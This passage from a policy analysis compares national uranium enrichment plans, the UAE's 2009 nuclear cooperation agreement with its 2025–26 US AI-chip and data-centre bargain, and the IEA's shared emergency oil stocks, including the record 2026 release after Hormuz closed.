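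The war did not settle the question. A memorandum in June 2026 aimed to halt the fighting and allowed 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement (Arms Control Association, *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations*, 2026). In November, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites, and Western governments accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA was also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let the agency inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

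### South Korea's customers

South Korea has a much more ordinary energy-security case for enrichment. It runs 26 reactors, imports all their fuel and gets more than 30% of it from Russia, according to a professor quoted by Nuclear Engineering International. For decades the United States refused to let it enrich uranium. In November 2025 the White House instead promised to support "the process that will lead to" South Korean enrichment, as quoted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025).

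The two governments' 2015 agreement already allows a joint commission to identify options for enrichment up to 20%, and officials discussed this in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*. By September they were negotiating the scope of a programme, which would not include American technology.

South Korea wanted enrichment well before Russia's invasion of Ukraine made its fuel imports look risky. Carnegie Endowment (2014) reported that the country's nuclear establishment considered enrichment critical for South Korea as both a consumer and an exporter of nuclear energy. South Korean companies that build reactors abroad compete with suppliers that include fuel in the deal. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* adds Seoul's argument that enriching fuel for these reactors would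 also benefit its American partners. A fuel guarantee or a contract with Urenco could protect South Korea against losing Russian fuel, but neither would give it enrichment to sell.

It is harder to rule out that South Korea wants the option to build nuclear weapons. It also plans nuclear-powered submarines, though its agreement with the United States covers only civil uses. Still, supply and exports are enough to explain its request.

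### What a national plant costs

National enrichment may not be more expensive than importing. Jo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Domestic Commercial Uranium Enrichment in the Republic of Korea*, estimate that a South Korean plant using American centrifuges could enrich uranium for $98 per SWU, while long-term contracts cost about $170. On those figures, South Korea would give up a saving if it relied on a fuel guarantee instead of enriching its own uranium.

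The estimate depends heavily on the plant's size and the interest rate. The plant would produce 3.8 million SWU a year. South Korea's reactors need about 2.6 million, assuming roughly 100,000 SWU for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, so the country would have to export nearly a third of the output. The estimate also uses a cost of capital of only 1% a year. At 7%, a more commercial rate, annual capital charges would roughly double and the cost would rise to about $164, not counting the extra interest during construction.

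A country with two reactors would need a plant of only about 200,000 SWU. Jo and colleagues give a formula for plants with European centrifuges, in which construction cost rises more slowly than capacity:

Cost in $ billion = 0.0107 × (capacity in thousands of SWU)^0.72

For 200,000 SWU this gives about $490 million. At the paper's American wages, electricity prices and 1.9% cost of capital, each SWU would then cost about $240, made up of $121 in capital, $88 in labour, $24 in materials and $7 in electricity.

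| Source of enrichment | Capacity, SWU a year | Cost of capital | Cost per SWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large South Korean plant | 3.8 million | 1% | $98 |
| The same plant | 3.8 million | 7% | At least $164 |
| Small national plant | 200,000 | 1.9% | $240 |
| Long-term contract | | | About $170 |

The small plant is clearly a bad investment, but not a ruinous one:

200,000 × ($240 − $170) = $14 million a year

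Spread over the output of two large reactors, this comes to less than a dollar per megawatt-hour. A government that wants the plant for prestige or as a weapons option could easily pay that. This figure holds only if someone will sell the government working centrifuges. A country that has to develop its own will pay much more and wait much longer, which is probably a bigger deterrent than the price of the finished plant.

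The economic case for national enrichment also depends on the market price. Macdonald's *More than We Need* found a world surplus of enrichment capacity that was unlikely to run out soon, and its foreword concluded that there was no legitimate economic reason to build new national plants. That argument is weaker at $170 per SWU, though a plant that opens in the 2030s may face a lower price.

### Saudi Arabia before its first reactor

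Saudi Arabia has no power reactors but plans two. Its energy minister said in 2023 that it would develop the entire fuel cycle, for its own use and for export. The kingdom's known uranium deposits would be "severely uneconomic" to mine, according to an international survey cited by Arms Control Association (2026). Saudi Arabia could get a long-term fuel supply with its reactors, since Rosatom, one of the four bidders, prefers contracts that include fuel for the reactor's lifetime.

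Security of supply is therefore a weak explanation for Saudi Arabia's interest in enrichment. Commercial ambition and concern about Iran are better ones. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". Nobody has shown that Saudi Arabia has broken its treaty obligations, and its leaders may want only the option of building a bomb, or the bargaining power that comes with it.

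For more than a decade, American negotiators asked Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009. It refused, and in July 2026 the two governments signed a 123 agreement without that condition. If both agree in writing after a two-year joint study, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium to 5%, and to as much as 20% after a further study. The agreement doesn't require the Additional Protocol, and it takes effect unless Congress blocks it within 90 days of continuous session. According to press reports cited by the association, Saudi Arabia could pursue its own programme after ten years if the joint study recommended against an American-built plant.

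### What studies of nuclear supply have found

Most countries with reactors have never tried to enrich uranium commercially. Their reasons are hard to establish because governments rarely explain why they didn't build a plant. Duchene and Hall observe that many states are content to buy fuel on the market but reluctant to give up the option of enriching. Cheap imports, small reactor fleets and American pressure could each explain why countries have held back, and it is hard to find a government that has credited its decision to a fuel reserve.

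Statistical research is of limited help because most of it measures weapons programmes, not enrichment plants. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced a military threat. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries that received sensitive assistance, such as help with bomb designs or enrichment and reprocessing plants, were more likely to acquire weapons.

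If Fuhrmann is right, even ordinary civil cooperation carries some risk, because it trains people and builds institutions. Kroenig's results suggest that the main danger is the technology for making bomb material, so it would be sensible to guarantee fuel but withhold that technology. Both findings could partly reflect governments already interested in weapons seeking assistance.

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) identifies a similar selection problem in research on sanctions. Sanctions look ineffective because the countries most vulnerable to them give up before anyone imposes them, so the cases left to study mainly involve stubborn countries. Miller found that since the 1970s, when American threats became credible, countries that depended on the United States had rarely started weapons programmes. Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues from the historical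 record in *Supply to Deny* (2020) that nuclear assistance also gave Washington influence, which it used to bring countries into the non-proliferation system.

Miller's and Gibbons's findings suggest that foreign supply restrains buyers partly because the supplier could stop it. A guarantee that nobody could withdraw would reassure the buyer but remove some of that restraint. This makes the supplier states' insistence on approving each transfer look more reasonable, even though it made their promises less credible and helped make the talks of the 1980s fail.

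### The right to enrich

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Many governments in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, object that the world will be permanently divided into suppliers and clients if the countries that already enrich keep their plants and everyone else accepts a guarantee. On this view, a more reliable guarantee is worse, because it strengthens the argument that newcomers don't need their own plants.

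Defenders of the IAEA bank reply that member states keep the right to build their own enrichment plants, as the IAEA states. This is a good legal answer, but it also means that a country can rely on the bank while building a centrifuge plant. The bank can therefore discourage enrichment only by making it seem unnecessary.

The suspicion behind the objection also has some basis. *Stemming the Spread of Enrichment Technology* proposes combining long-term fuel guarantees with objective criteria for new plants, partly to "de-legitimize" states that seek enrichment without adequate justification, which is close to what the objectors fear. Common criteria would at least be fairer than present American policy. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, point out that the United States has been ready to use force to stop enrichment in Iran while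 tolerating its spread to South Korea and Saudi Arabia. A government watching this could reasonably conclude that its rights depend on its relations with the United States.

### Owning a share without the technology

Joint ownership is meant to satisfy more of the five motives. A partner can share in a plant's output, as at Angarsk, without learning how the centrifuges work. In a black-box arrangement, the supplier installs sealed machines and keeps their design secret from the host. France and the United States both have plants with centrifuges derived from Urenco's technology. Jo and colleagues explain that the treaties covering these plants keep the core technology from the recipient. China has hosted foreign centrifuges on similar terms.

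All three hosts already had nuclear weapons, so they had little reason to try to get at the sealed technology. The United States has never supplied such a plant to a country without nuclear weapons, and Saudi Arabia would be the first. The Arms Control Association warns that information could leak during the joint study or through safety regulation, and that the Saudi government could seize the plant if relations broke down. Jo and colleagues add that secrecy makes inspection harder unless the designers plan for the IAEA's needs from the start. Urenco had a serious leak in the 1970s, when A.Q. Khan took centrifuge designs while working for a subcontractor of its Dutch partner.

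Putting the plant in another country avoids most of these dangers, but it lets the host decide who receives the uranium, as happened to Iran with Eurodif. Urenco's founders, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany, avoided both problems because each has a plant at home and they share control of the technology. That took more trust than Iran and its neighbours, for example, have in one another.

Joint ownership can make supply less certain for customers without a stake. In the late 1970s, Dutch objections held up a Urenco contract to supply Brazil, even though Britain and West Germany were willing to go ahead.

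## Access in return for restraint in the UAE's nuclear and AI agreements

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up uranium enrichment in a 2009 cooperation agreement with the United States, before it had built any reactors. This was a conditional bargain, in which the buyer gives up or limits a capability in return for supply. In 2025 the UAE made another bargain with the United States, for AI chips. American officials asked for quite different things in that agreement, and the UAE stands to gain a large new capability rather than give one up.

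### What the UAE gave up and received in 2009

In a policy paper of March 2008, the UAE government voluntarily renounced enrichment and reprocessing in favour of long-term foreign fuel supply. The UAE and the United States signed a first version of their agreement in January 2009, then reopened it to make this policy a legal obligation. They signed the final text, printed in U.S. Congress' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), on 21 May. It took effect on 17 December, according to Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009).

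Article 7 bars the UAE from enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel on its territory, and from having plants that make heavy water or plutonium fuel. The UAE may still make ordinary fuel assemblies, the step that the IAEA bank doesn't cover. The article also doesn't stop it from buying a share of an enrichment plant abroad, as Iran did with Eurodif.

In return, the UAE got access to American nuclear technology, which it needed for Barakah, its first nuclear power station. The Korea Electric Power Corporation (Kepco) built the four reactors, but their design includes a good deal of American technology, and Westinghouse was a major contractor. The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) concludes that these reasons alone made the agreement essential.

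The promise about fuel is much weaker. The United States agreed only to "endeavor" to do whatever is "necessary and feasible" to keep fuel arriving, including exporting it on time. The provision on how much enriched uranium the UAE may hold is more useful. The two governments must take account of the UAE's decision not to enrich when they set the limit, which gives the UAE an argument for keeping a reserve at home.

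Barakah's owner, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation, relied on the market for fuel, with the American promise as at most a back-up. World Nuclear News' *USA signs 123 Agreement with UAE* had reported that the UAE would buy from "reliable international suppliers". In 2012 the corporation spread its first fuel contracts, meant to cover about 15 years, over six companies. They included three enrichers, Urenco, Areva (now Orano) and Rosatom's export arm, so the loss of one would have left two others. Fabrication was the weak point, because a Kepco subsidiary was to make all the assemblies.

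### What happens if either side stops

The IAEA inspects all the UAE's nuclear activities, and the UAE had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license any exports. If the IAEA stopped inspecting, the United States could review designs, demand records and send its own inspectors.

If the UAE broke Article 7, the United States could stop cooperating, end the agreement on 90 days' notice and require the return of material and equipment it had supplied. It would have to pay fair market value for them. It would also have to consider whether the breach was deliberate and, if it wasn't, try to give the UAE a chance to correct it.

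A US failure to supply fuel would have no comparable consequences. Either government may end the agreement if the other seriously breaches one of six articles, but the article on fuel supply isn't among them. The agreement therefore gives the UAE no right to start enriching if American fuel stops arriving. The supply promise lasts only 30 years, until December 2039, whereas the ban on enrichment continues for as long as material or equipment covered by the agreement remains in the country. If Barakah's first reactor, which started up in 2020, runs for 60 years, the ban could outlast the promise by four decades.

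The UAE did win one unusual protection. When it asks for American consent, for example to reprocess spent fuel abroad, the United States may not withhold that consent to gain "any commercial or economic advantage". The agreement also gives advance approval for sending spent fuel to France or Britain, although any plutonium recovered there can't return to the UAE without a further agreement.

### The equal-terms clause

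A country that accepts strict conditions early risks seeing its neighbours get better terms later. The UAE therefore obtained a clause, modelled on the 1981 US agreement with Egypt, entitling it to terms no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. Commentators often describe the clause as a right to reopen the deal. Nour Eid, a researcher quoted by DW, says the UAE reserved "the right to renegotiate".

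The text gives the UAE less than that. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE may ask for the details and then for consultations about "the possibility of amending" its own agreement. The United States must consult, but any amendment needs its consent, and Article 7 binds the UAE in the meantime.

After the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran continue enriching uranium, members of Congress asked whether any country wanted to change its own commitments. According to Arab News' *UAE has ‘right to enrich uranium’*, Frank Klotz, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, knew of no such request from the UAE. The clause would have been hard to invoke anyway, because it covers American agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation, and the Iran deal was not one of these.

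### What became of the gold standard

The UAE's renunciation became known as the gold standard, a label for 123 agreements in which the partner legally gives up enrichment and reprocessing. President Obama told Congress that the agreement could be a model for the region. There was some reason to hope so, since Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had made similar but preliminary commitments in 2008, as the Arms Control Association reported at the time. But the UAE is still the only state in the region bound by such a ban, according to *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe.

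The American agreement with Saudi Arabia, signed in July 2026, abandons the standard. It opens a route to enrichment through a joint study, and its inspection terms are looser. Instead of the Additional Protocol, the two governments agreed on extra IAEA inspections at sites where they cooperate, with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if inspectors are already there. The Arms Control Association points out that these rules wouldn't cover uranium mining or milling that Saudi Arabia did alone, and don't appear to let inspectors demand access to undeclared sites, where a government would be most likely to hide a weapons programme.

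On 3 December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that the agreement would take effect later that month. President Trump had said it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement's text contains no such condition. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and could still obstruct the deal. Congress once made export licences for China depend on non-proliferation conditions and could do the same for Saudi Arabia.

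Once the Saudi agreement is in force, the UAE will have a good case for consultations. American officials could reply that they have not yet allowed Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium, since that requires the study and then written consent. But the lighter inspections would apply from the start. The UAE might also struggle to learn exactly what Saudi Arabia got. Two side letters to the Saudi agreement are confidential, and the equal-terms clause requires disclosure only as far as American law and the agreement with the other state allow.

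The Washington think tank FDD (2026) expects Turkey and Egypt, and possibly Qatar and Oman, to ask for enrichment or reprocessing too. The equal-terms clause was supposed to deter Washington from making exceptions, but it was evidently too weak.

This history also weakens the case for the gold standard as a general model. The UAE had no enrichment plant or enrichment industry, and Eid thinks it wanted nuclear power mainly for the prestige of being the first Arab country to have it. It therefore gave up little by renouncing enrichment. Saudi Arabia, which wanted enrichment, would not make the same promise.

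### The AI bargain of 2025

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the US and UAE governments announced an AI partnership and a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the construction. Its controlling owner is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

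Washington had restricted chip exports to the UAE because of the country's close ties with China. According to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In return, it would get Nvidia chips and other advanced American technology.

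The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster costing about $30 billion, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The wider campus is meant for large American cloud companies and other big enterprises, which could serve customers across the region and the developing world. The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* says nearly half the world's population is close enough to the campus to get fast service. The UAE expects to use some of the capacity itself. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. This is a project partner's estimate of capacity and doesn't entitle any Emirati ministry to a particular share.

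The two governments announced the bargain before they had settled its security terms. In June 2025, American officials still had to decide on the conditions for exporting the chips and how to enforce them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. The investment terms also caused delay. Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* reports that the first export approval came after months of negotiation, and that Nvidia's chief executive had complained about how long it was taking to settle the UAE's investments in the United States. The United States was using its consent to chip exports to secure an economic advantage, a use of consent that the nuclear agreement forbids for nuclear trade.

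### Licences, chips and the Gulf war

In November 2025 the United States authorised exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to G42. About six months later, the UAE embassy said the first batch had arrived, as quoted in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) infers from reported export agreements that G42, Oracle or both could buy 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. The Carnegie model's figure of about 39,000 chips for a 100-megawatt data centre gives a rough idea of how far that would go:

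| Stage | Power | Chips needed | Years at 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 MW | 78,000 | Less than 1 |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 390,000 | About 4 |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 1.95 million | Nearly 20 |

Each newer chip draws more power, so a later building would need fewer of them, and other American companies on the campus could bring their own chips. Even so, a quota of this size would have suited the first phase far better than the whole plan.

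Washington removed much of this constraint on 10 July 2026, when the Commerce Department moved the UAE into group A:5, a category for trusted partners that no Arab state had joined before (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). The UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and approved American companies can now import AI chips without a licence. Commerce's reasons included trade, investment and the UAE's "key role" in the war against Iran (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

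The same rule provided for favourable review of applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with Trump's family. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called on Lutnick to testify. Whether or not the investment influenced the rule, another government couldn't easily copy the UAE's route to licence-free chips.

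The war brought the UAE closer to Washington, but it also made the country's data centres a target. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. A drone launched towards the Barakah nuclear plant in May did no serious damage.

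By September, Emirati officials were revising the plan. Sources told Reuters that the first phase would go ahead with added protection, but that the rest would probably be spread over several sites, with some buildings underground and the most sensitive data perhaps inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Dispersal would make the capacity harder to destroy, but it would probably cost more, and each new site would need its own power and cooling. Power is already a concern because the full campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), which is roughly what Barakah produces.

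The first 200 MW missed its original date. An executive had promised it for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). On 8 December, G42's data-centre company said it had finished the two buildings and was beginning to commission them, as reported in Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. In late 2026 the UAE had export permission and a first delivery of chips, but the campus was not yet in service. The two buildings account for 4% of the planned 5 GW.

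### The terms side by side

| | Nuclear agreement, 2009 | AI bargain, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What the UAE gives up | Enrichment and reprocessing on its territory | AI ties with China |
| What else it provides | Full access for inspectors | Investment in American data centres |
| What it receives | Reactor technology and a best-efforts promise of fuel | Chips and a campus run with American companies |
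| How Washington checks | IAEA inspections, with American ones as a fallback | Export rules and American operators; little is public about inspections |
| How the UAE could reverse its concession | With American consent, or by breaking the agreement | By resuming ties with China, at the risk of losing chips |
| What Washington can withdraw | Future exports, and material already supplied | Future chips, the licence exemption and American services |

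It is much easier to verify that the UAE isn't enriching uranium than that it has cut its AI ties with China. A centrifuge plant needs a building and uranium, and it can leave traces that inspectors detect. AI ties include research partnerships, investments, staff and customers, and the US and the UAE could disagree about what counts as a tie. Inspectors could count the chips in Abu Dhabi, but that wouldn't show who was using them over the internet. It helps that Oracle and OpenAI run the site, because they can see much of what their own customers do.

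The concessions also differ in how quickly the UAE could reverse them. If it left the nuclear agreement, it would still need many years to build an enrichment industry. But it could resume work with a Chinese AI company within weeks, and it would still have the chips already delivered to Abu Dhabi. Its investments in American data centres are harder to reverse because they are under American jurisdiction.

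If Washington stopped supplying new chips, the UAE would feel the effects slowly, because its installed chips would keep working for several years while falling behind newer ones. Losing access to American models or cloud services would hurt at once. The UAE had no special protection when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, a month before the country gained its new export status. That status allows it to import chips without a licence, but the announcement doesn't guarantee access to any particular model.

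### Secure access, Gulf leverage or dependence

Supporters can point to the UAE as proof that a country can earn reliable access. It went from restricted buyer to licence-free importer within about 14 months of the partnership's announcement, and its status improved during a war. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the project as a model, describing it as the first partnership in a programme to help governments build "sovereign AI capability" in coordination with the US government.

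But few countries could match what the UAE offered. The US Commerce Department valued the UAE's direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and the UAE also helped Washington in a war. A smaller importer could promise to avoid Chinese AI and accept inspections, as the UAE accepted nuclear inspections in 2009, but it could not invest a comparable sum. If capital and military help earned the UAE its access, the precedent is mainly useful to rich allies. The Saudi agreement should also make the next buyer cautious, because it shows how quickly Washington may offer a neighbour easier terms. A buyer making concessions for AI access would want a stronger equal-terms clause than the UAE's, perhaps one that suspended the buyer's obligations until it received the better terms.

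Critics worry that the chips give the Gulf leverage. A host government controls the police, courts and electricity supply, and American companies can't move a finished data centre. If those companies come to depend on Abu Dhabi for much of their computing capacity, the UAE could ask for favours in return for keeping the data centres running, or relax its promises about China. The Arms Control Association has warned that Saudi Arabia could seize an American-built enrichment plant. The UAE could likewise seize a data centre, but it would lose the American software and the supply of replacement chips.

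For now, the UAE is the more dependent side. Its exemption from licensing rests on an American regulation that the Commerce Department can replace. A private letter like the one Anthropic received could stop a single American supplier even sooner. The UAE could turn to Chinese chips, but China makes far fewer of them, and the UAE would probably lose access to American chips if it switched. Its best protection is that a cut-off would also hurt the United States, through lost sales, stranded American equipment and a quarrel with an ally it needs against Iran.

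That protection should grow with the campus. Losing 200 MW would set OpenAI back and humiliate the UAE. If the campus had 5 GW, American companies would have to replace the equivalent of fifty 100-megawatt data centres, and American officials would have to justify that loss to them before cutting off the UAE.

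## Shared emergency oil stocks

Oil importers insure one another against a cut-off through the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of 32 industrialised countries that is separate from the nuclear inspectors of the IAEA. Its members have promised to hold emergency oil stocks and release them together when supply fails. The exporter that caused the shortage cannot block a release, because the oil has already left its territory. Members have made six joint releases since 1974, and the sixth, in 2026, was by far the largest.

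### How oil companies spread the shortage of 1973

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands, which they regarded as Israel's supporters. By December the world outside the communist bloc had lost about 4.4 million barrels a day, or roughly 9% of its supply.

The two embargoed countries were not much shorter of oil than the rest, because a few large Western companies still handled most of the world's traded oil. These companies sent Arab oil to countries that were not on the list, and oil from Iran, Venezuela and other producers to those that were. *The Prize* (1991), Daniel Yergin's history of the industry, recounts that the British prime minister, Edward Heath, asked the heads of BP and Shell to favour Britain. They refused, and BP's chairman wanted written instructions naming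 the countries that should go without, which Heath did not give. BP could refuse because Heath had only made a request, whereas Anthropic received a legal order in June 2026.

Rerouting spread the shortage without reducing it, and the price of crude had roughly quadrupled by January 1974. Governments had also learned that their fuel supply depended on oil companies' decisions. In November 1974, sixteen of them signed an agreement that created the IEA and set rules for the next emergency. France, which disliked the idea of a bloc of oil-consuming countries confronting the Arab states, stayed out until 1992.

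### The 90-day obligation

Each member must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net oil imports, up from 60 days at first. Japan imports nearly all its oil. If its net imports are 3 million barrels a day, a round figure, it must hold:

90 × 3 million = 270 million barrels

The IEA counts only 90% of the oil in storage, because some of it lies at the bottom of tanks where pumps can't reach it. Japan therefore needs about 300 million barrels in its tanks.

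Members may store crude or refined fuel, and IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes three ways of holding it:

- **Government stocks:** the state buys the oil and keeps it for emergencies, as the United States does.
- **Agency stocks:** a separate body holds the oil under a special law, as in Germany.
- **Industry obligations:** importers, refiners or wholesalers must keep a minimum amount, as in Britain. In an emergency the government lowers the minimum.

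Requiring companies to hold emergency oil stocks costs taxpayers little, but lowering the required minimum usually lets companies sell without forcing them to, so a company that expects higher prices next month has a reason to wait.

A country may hold some of its emergency oil abroad. If it is short of storage, it can buy "tickets", which are paid options on oil in someone else's tanks. The IEA counts foreign stocks only if the two governments have signed an agreement guaranteeing access in a crisis. The buyer still has to trust the host government, as it would with the uranium in South Carolina or at Angarsk.

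The obligation suits today's oil trade less well than it did the trade of 1974. Net exporters such as Canada and Norway have no obligation, and the United States, which now exports more oil than it imports, needs few stocks to comply. But the United States holds the largest government reserve of any member, so the scheme depends heavily on oil that its rules don't require.

### The sharing formula

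The 1974 agreement also contained a formula for dividing up scarce oil. It applied when the group as a whole lost at least 7% of its normal supply. Every member first had to cut consumption by 7%, or by 10% if the loss reached 12%. The members then covered the remaining gap from their stocks, in proportion to the stocks each was obliged to hold. A member's supply right was:

supply right = permitted consumption − required stock draw

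A member whose imports and domestic production came to less than its supply right could claim the difference from the others, and a member with more than its right had to give up the excess.

Suppose a group has two members, each using 1,000 barrels a day, all of it imported, with equal stock obligations. An embargo aimed mainly at the first reduces the group's supply by 10%:

| Barrels a day | Embargoed member | Other member |
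|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Imports after the embargo | 820 | 980 |
| Permitted consumption, after a 7% cut | 930 | 930 |
| Required stock draw | 30 | 30 |
| Supply right | 900 | 900 |
| Transfer | Receives 80 | Gives up 80 |

Both end up with 930 barrels, so the exporter can't single out either of them. The companies had done this work informally in 1973, and it now became a duty between governments. If a single member lost more than 7% while the group did not, a separate rule required that member to absorb the first 7% itself and the others to share the rest.

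The release rule was unusually strict. Once the IEA's staff found that the loss had passed the threshold, the measures took effect unless a large majority of members voted to stop them, so an unwilling government could not block help by withholding its consent.

### Why members never used the formula

The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 was the formula's first real test. The group's loss stayed below 7%, so the system did not start, but the price of oil more than doubled as companies and governments bid against one another to fill their tanks. The threshold measured lost supply, so it gave no protection against panic over a smaller shortage. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) reports that Sweden asked for help under the rule for single members and did not get it. Swedish price controls had contributed to the country's shortage, since sellers could earn more elsewhere.

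The oil trade was also changing. Producer governments had taken over the oilfields, so the Western companies no longer controlled enough crude to carry out such a plan. More oil was sold in single deals at the day's price, so a member that was short could usually buy a cargo if it paid enough, and compulsory transfers began to look slow and clumsy.

In 1984 the members agreed on a looser method, called collective action, which they have used ever since. They release stocks into the world market together and let buyers decide where the oil goes. IEA staff first estimate the lost supply, the spare production capacity and the commercial stocks available, and the governments then decide whether to act. Under IEA guidance, this should take a couple of days, and each member contributes according to its share of the group's oil consumption. The system is more flexible because it has no fixed threshold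 for acting, but this also means that no member has a right to a release.

| Date | Cause | Amount offered |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | Up to 2.5 million barrels a day, including fuel savings |
| September 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | 60 million barrels |
| June 2011 | Libyan civil war | 60 million barrels |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels |
| April 2022 | The same war | 120 million barrels |
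| March 2026 | Closure of the Strait of Hormuz | 400 million barrels |

### The release of March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Before the attack, tankers carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day, around a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf. By the time the IEA acted, exports through the strait had fallen to less than a tenth of their earlier level, according to Oil Review Middle East's *IEA Member countries to release emergency reserves* (2026).

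On 11 March, all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, more than twice the total for 2022, as Xu (2026), in *IEA launches record strategic oil release as Middle East war disrupts supply*, reported. The national pledges came to slightly more. A table from the IEA (2026) gives this breakdown, which the agency called provisional:

| Country | Million barrels | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | Government stocks, all crude |
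| Japan | 79.8 | 54.0 government crude, 25.8 industry fuels |
| Canada | 23.6 | Extra production |
| South Korea | 22.5 | Not yet specified |
| Germany | 19.5 | Public stocks |
| France | 14.6 | Not yet specified |
| United Kingdom | 14.0 | Industry stocks, mostly refined fuels |
| Turkey | 11.7 | Industry stocks, mostly refined fuels |
| Spain | 11.6 | Industry stocks, all refined fuels |
| Italy | 10.0 | Industry stocks, all refined fuels |
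| Twenty others | 46.7 | Mixed |
| Total | 426 | 280 public stocks, 119 industry stocks, 28 extra production |

Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026) equated the release to about 26 days of the crude that normally passes through the strait. If refined fuels are included, it would last only 20 days. That overstates the problem, because Gulf producers found other routes for some of their oil. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) relays the IEA's estimate that world supply from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. Over those seven months the loss was:

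8 million × 214 days ≈ 1.7 billion barrels

By 15 October, members had released about 330 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). The largest reserve release in history therefore replaced about a fifth of the missing oil. Lower consumption offset much more of it. World demand was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and 3.8 million lower in the third, a total of about 800 million barrels. High prices and rationing account for much of that drop, though electric cars also reduced demand.

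Brent crude, the main international benchmark, still cost over $100 a barrel a week after the announcement, according to the news report *Oil Prices*. It passed $125 in April and settled at around $90 by late August, even though a truce between the United States and Iran had collapsed in July. On 13 November it was just under $96. Waters reported in *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out* that by October the strait was carrying 11.8 million barrels a day, partly because tankers were crossing with their tracking signals off. The IEA expected supply to exceed demand in the last quarter of the year.

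### Plenty of crude, too little diesel

The shortage of refined fuel was worse than the shortage of crude. *Beyond Crude* (Mitrova, Palacios and Sternoff, 2026), a Columbia University commentary, reports that refined fuels were selling at $150 to $190 a barrel in August. The war had damaged refineries in the Gulf, Ukrainian drones had hit many in Russia, and China was limiting its exports. About 70% of the IEA's release was crude, which must be refined before vehicles can use it. The fuel bank in Kazakhstan has a similar weakness because it holds no finished fuel assemblies.

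Europe was better prepared for this than the United States. EU law requires members to keep at least a third of their emergency stocks as specified refined products, and roughly two-thirds of Europe's first pledges were refined products. The American reserve holds only crude. That made sense when the United States had spare refining capacity, but by August its refineries were running at 97% of capacity.

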